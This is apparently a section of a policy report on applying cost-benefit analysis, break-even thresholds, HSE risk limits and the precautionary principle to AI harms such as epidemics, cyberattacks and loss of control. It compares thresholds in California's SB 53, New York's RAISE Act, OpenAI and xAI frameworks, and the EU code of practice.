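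The programme might prevent several kinds of harm, so it doesn't have to pass on any single row. Suppose it prevents two large cyberattacks, together worth $2 billion, and lowers the chance of the blackout by 1 in 50, worth $4.9 billion. If it also lowers the chance of the epidemic by 1 in 400, worth $3.6 billion, the total is about $10.4 billion, just above the cost.

Smaller incidents may therefore contribute much of the benefit. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that people have concentrated on radical abundance and extinction and neglected the many possible futures in between. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. The harms in Jackson and Frelinger's scenarios range from millions of dollars to billions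 or more. Incidents at the lower end happen often enough to count, so the benefit of preventing them is much easier to check than the benefit of preventing extinction.

The last row of the table shows how someone could abuse the method. Hardly anyone could prove that a $10 billion programme would *not* lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 480,000, but the same is true of many useless programmes. The threshold is only the reduction in risk that a supporter has to believe in. The argument becomes persuasive when independent evidence puts the likely reduction well above the threshold, or when even sceptics' estimates exceed it. The sum is modest, at about 0.03% of one year's American GDP, while Jones thinks as much as 5% a year could be justified.

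### Solving for a missing price

The same method works when the probability is available but the price is missing. Suppose a safeguard against fake recordings costs £5 million and would lower the chance that fakes decide a general election by 2 percentage points. (Both figures are invented.) Without a disproportion factor, the safeguard is worth buying if preventing that outcome is worth at least

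$$\frac{£5 \text{ million}}{0.02} = £250 \text{ million}$$

or about £9 for each of Britain's 28 million households. With a factor of 10, the threshold is 90p.

Officials can decide whether an honest election is worth more than £9 a household without knowing what it is worth. Most people would probably say immediately that it is. If the safeguard cost £5 billion, the threshold would be about £9,000 a household and the question would be much harder. This approach lets elected representatives make the judgement openly, without an economist inventing a price, but it doesn't answer Sagoff's objection that citizens shouldn't buy elections.

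The 2% is the weak point because researchers struggle to measure whether a particular campaign changed any votes. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation with 0.2% and 0.02%, which raise the threshold to £90 and £900.

### Extending HSE's limit to larger disasters

HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people, 1 in 5,000 a year, uses no price for a death and no cost of prevention. To apply it to a larger disaster, an analyst can lower the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. For an AI-enabled epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the limit becomes

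$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{10 \text{ million}}$$

a year. An accident exactly at either limit causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year.

HSE never proposed this extension. It based its figure on the risks society had been prepared to tolerate from industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and nobody was thinking about a disaster 2,000 times as large.

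Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have used a stricter rule than the proportional one. They lower the permitted frequency with the square of the death toll, so an accident ten times as large must be 100 times less likely. Starting from HSE's figure, that rule would give 1 in 20 billion for 100,000 deaths. It assumes that people especially dislike large accidents, but the evidence for this is weak, so the proportional rule seems better.

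A more serious difficulty arises as the exposed population grows. A chemical site endangers a few thousand neighbours, while a widely used AI model might endanger everyone. If an accident would kill all 8.2 billion people, the proportional limit is about 1 in 820 billion a year. But HSE's limit for each member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. When an accident kills everyone, each person's risk equals the chance of the accident, so this second limit would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. The two limits differ by a factor of 82 million. A regulator would have to set a limit somewhere between them, and HSE's documents contain no guidance on where.

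Existing forecasts put the risk from AI far above the proportional limit. In the 2025 survey's influenza scenario, AI added about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic even with model safeguards and DNA screening in place, which is 10,000 times the limit of 1 in 10 million. Even the forecasts of the least worried quarter in the later survey, who put the total chance of a major outbreak at 1 in 20,000 or less, would not clearly place AI within the limit. If the chance were 1 in 20,000, a developer whose models accounted for 1% of it would be at five times the limit.

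One response is that the extended limit is too strict for a technology with such large benefits, and another is that frontier AI is too dangerous to release. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using an arms race and "speculative" existential risks as a pretext for discarding safety thresholds established in the nuclear era. This accusation is hard to prove, but it seems right that a developer that wants a looser limit than a chemical company gets should have to explain why, and should not be the one to grant it.

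### Turning a risk limit into a test result

Setting a limit on risk removes the need to price a harm, but not the need to estimate its probability. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aircraft makers can support such a figure by testing components and adding backups, but an AI developer can't support a figure of 1 in 10 million in the same way.

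Koessler and colleagues suggest using the risk limit earlier, to decide which test results should trigger extra safeguards. This means first setting the limit, then modeling how a capability could lead to harm, and finally working out how capable an AI system could become before its risk exceeded the limit.

As a rough example, the forecasts that accompanied the laboratory trial put the yearly risk of a major outbreak at 0.3% if novices' success rate was 5% and at 0.7% if it was 25%. If risk rises in a straight line between those points, each extra percentage point of success adds 0.02 percentage points of risk. A regulator that let AI add at most 0.1 percentage points above the 0.3% level would then require stronger safeguards once novices' success reached 10%, which a laboratory can measure. The straight line is a guess, and the regulator would have to revise it as evidence arrived.

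Setting the limit beforehand also stops a developer from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it tempts the developer to produce artificially low risk estimates. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits. Someone other than the developer should probably check the estimates.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

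American state laws now define catastrophic AI harm in numbers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The same damage could therefore fall outside the definition if a hacker closely directed the model.

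New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended law drops the prohibition and largely follows California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

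AI companies have chosen their own figures for large-scale harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's August 2025 framework focuses on misuse that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

| Rule | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial damage | Maximum probability |
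|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion | 50 or more (deaths only) | None | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | None |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None ("unreasonable risk") |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 (deaths only) | More than $1 billion | None |

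California's two thresholds are fairly consistent. At $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths are valued at $710 million, not far below $1 billion. OpenAI's thresholds are much further apart, since 2,000 deaths would be valued at $28 billion, while $200 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths. A much smaller loss therefore meets OpenAI's threshold if the loss is in lives.

The last column matters more for ALARP. A rule that specifies how bad a disaster is, but not how likely it is allowed to be, doesn't limit risk. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and how they assess them, but lets each company decide what chance of 50 deaths it will accept. A regulator could add a maximum frequency. HSE's 1 in 5,000 would be a natural starting point because it applies to almost the same death toll, so the regulator wouldn't have to extrapolate.

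The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about the decision itself. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The code applies this to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which is a societal harm that California leaves out. But the companies set the tiers themselves, usually in terms of what a model can do, and need not state a probability.

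Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this omission their main complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They examined five developers' frameworks, dated December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or included a plan to estimate it. They also object that the frameworks list known dangers as if there were no others. They say oil companies distinguish known risks from unknown ones and investigate near misses partly to identify the unknown ones.

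Collman and colleagues, who published their critique through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that creating superintelligence at the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest numbers to count against the companies. The numbers are useful even to people who don't share that expectation, because a stated guess of 1 in 1,000 gives outsiders something to challenge, which the word "acceptable" does not. A guess could be mistaken for a measurement, so the developer should publish the range and the reasoning with it.

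### When nobody can estimate the benefit

Sometimes an analyst can't estimate a safeguard's effect well enough even for a break-even calculation. Ireland's energy regulator, in guidance that UKOPA reproduces, tells companies to apply the precautionary principle if they can't assess a measure's benefit with enough certainty to tell whether it is reasonably practicable. A company can't refuse to act merely because it is uncertain.

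Without conditions on when the rule applies, anyone could trigger it by imagining a disaster. In 2002 a British interdepartmental group on risk proposed two conditions. There must be good reason, based on evidence or a plausible account of how it would happen, to think that serious harm might occur, and the uncertainty must be too great for an ordinary risk assessment. AI-assisted bioterrorism arguably meets both, since researchers can describe each step but disagree enormously about the overall risk. Loss of control clearly meets the second, but people still dispute how plausible the accounts of it are.

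Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of it forbids every option, because precautions also create risks. A developer that delays a model because it might help terrorists also delays any help the model would have given vaccine researchers. The principle seems clear only to someone who considers the risk of terrorism and ignores the delay to vaccine research.

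The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection in the 1980s. He argued that societies have become safer largely by trying things and learning from mistakes, so a rule that allows no trial without proof of safety would also prevent that learning. This argument is good for most technology, but much weaker for published model weights, which nobody can take back, and weakest for a loss of control from which people could not recover.

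Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. An ALARP analyst needs something close to this. The analyst could no longer refuse a safeguard because its benefit is uncertain, but could still refuse one because it has a very high cost or a serious side effect. Under such a rule, a developer should clearly run a £1 million test for a dangerous new capability. A £1 billion delay would need more support, such as evidence of a particular danger that the developer could investigate during the delay.

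The rule should also favour decisions the developer can reverse. A company that withholds a model's weights for six months can still publish them later. If six more months of testing might reveal a danger, waiting has a value that the ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out.

### Matching the tool to the harm

The choice of tool depends mostly on which number is missing.

| Harm | Most usable tool | What someone still has to judge |
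|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks that injure people | ALARP calculation with a factor of 10 | How many attacks the safeguard prevents |
| Fraud | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with ALARP's factor as an optional extra | How much of the fraud depends on AI |
| AI-assisted epidemic | Break-even analysis, with a risk limit for the whole industry | Whose forecasts to use and how strict the limit should be |
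| Lost livelihoods | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, showing winners and losers separately | How quickly people find other work, and who should compensate them |
| Manipulated elections and lost trust | Break-even analysis that solves for the missing price | Whether the protection is worth that much, which is a decision for elected representatives |
| Concentrated power | Legal limits on what companies and officials may do | Which powers nobody should hold |
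| Loss of control | A regulator's limit on its probability, with the precautionary rule for safeguards whose effect nobody can estimate | What probability is tolerable and which precautions cost too much |
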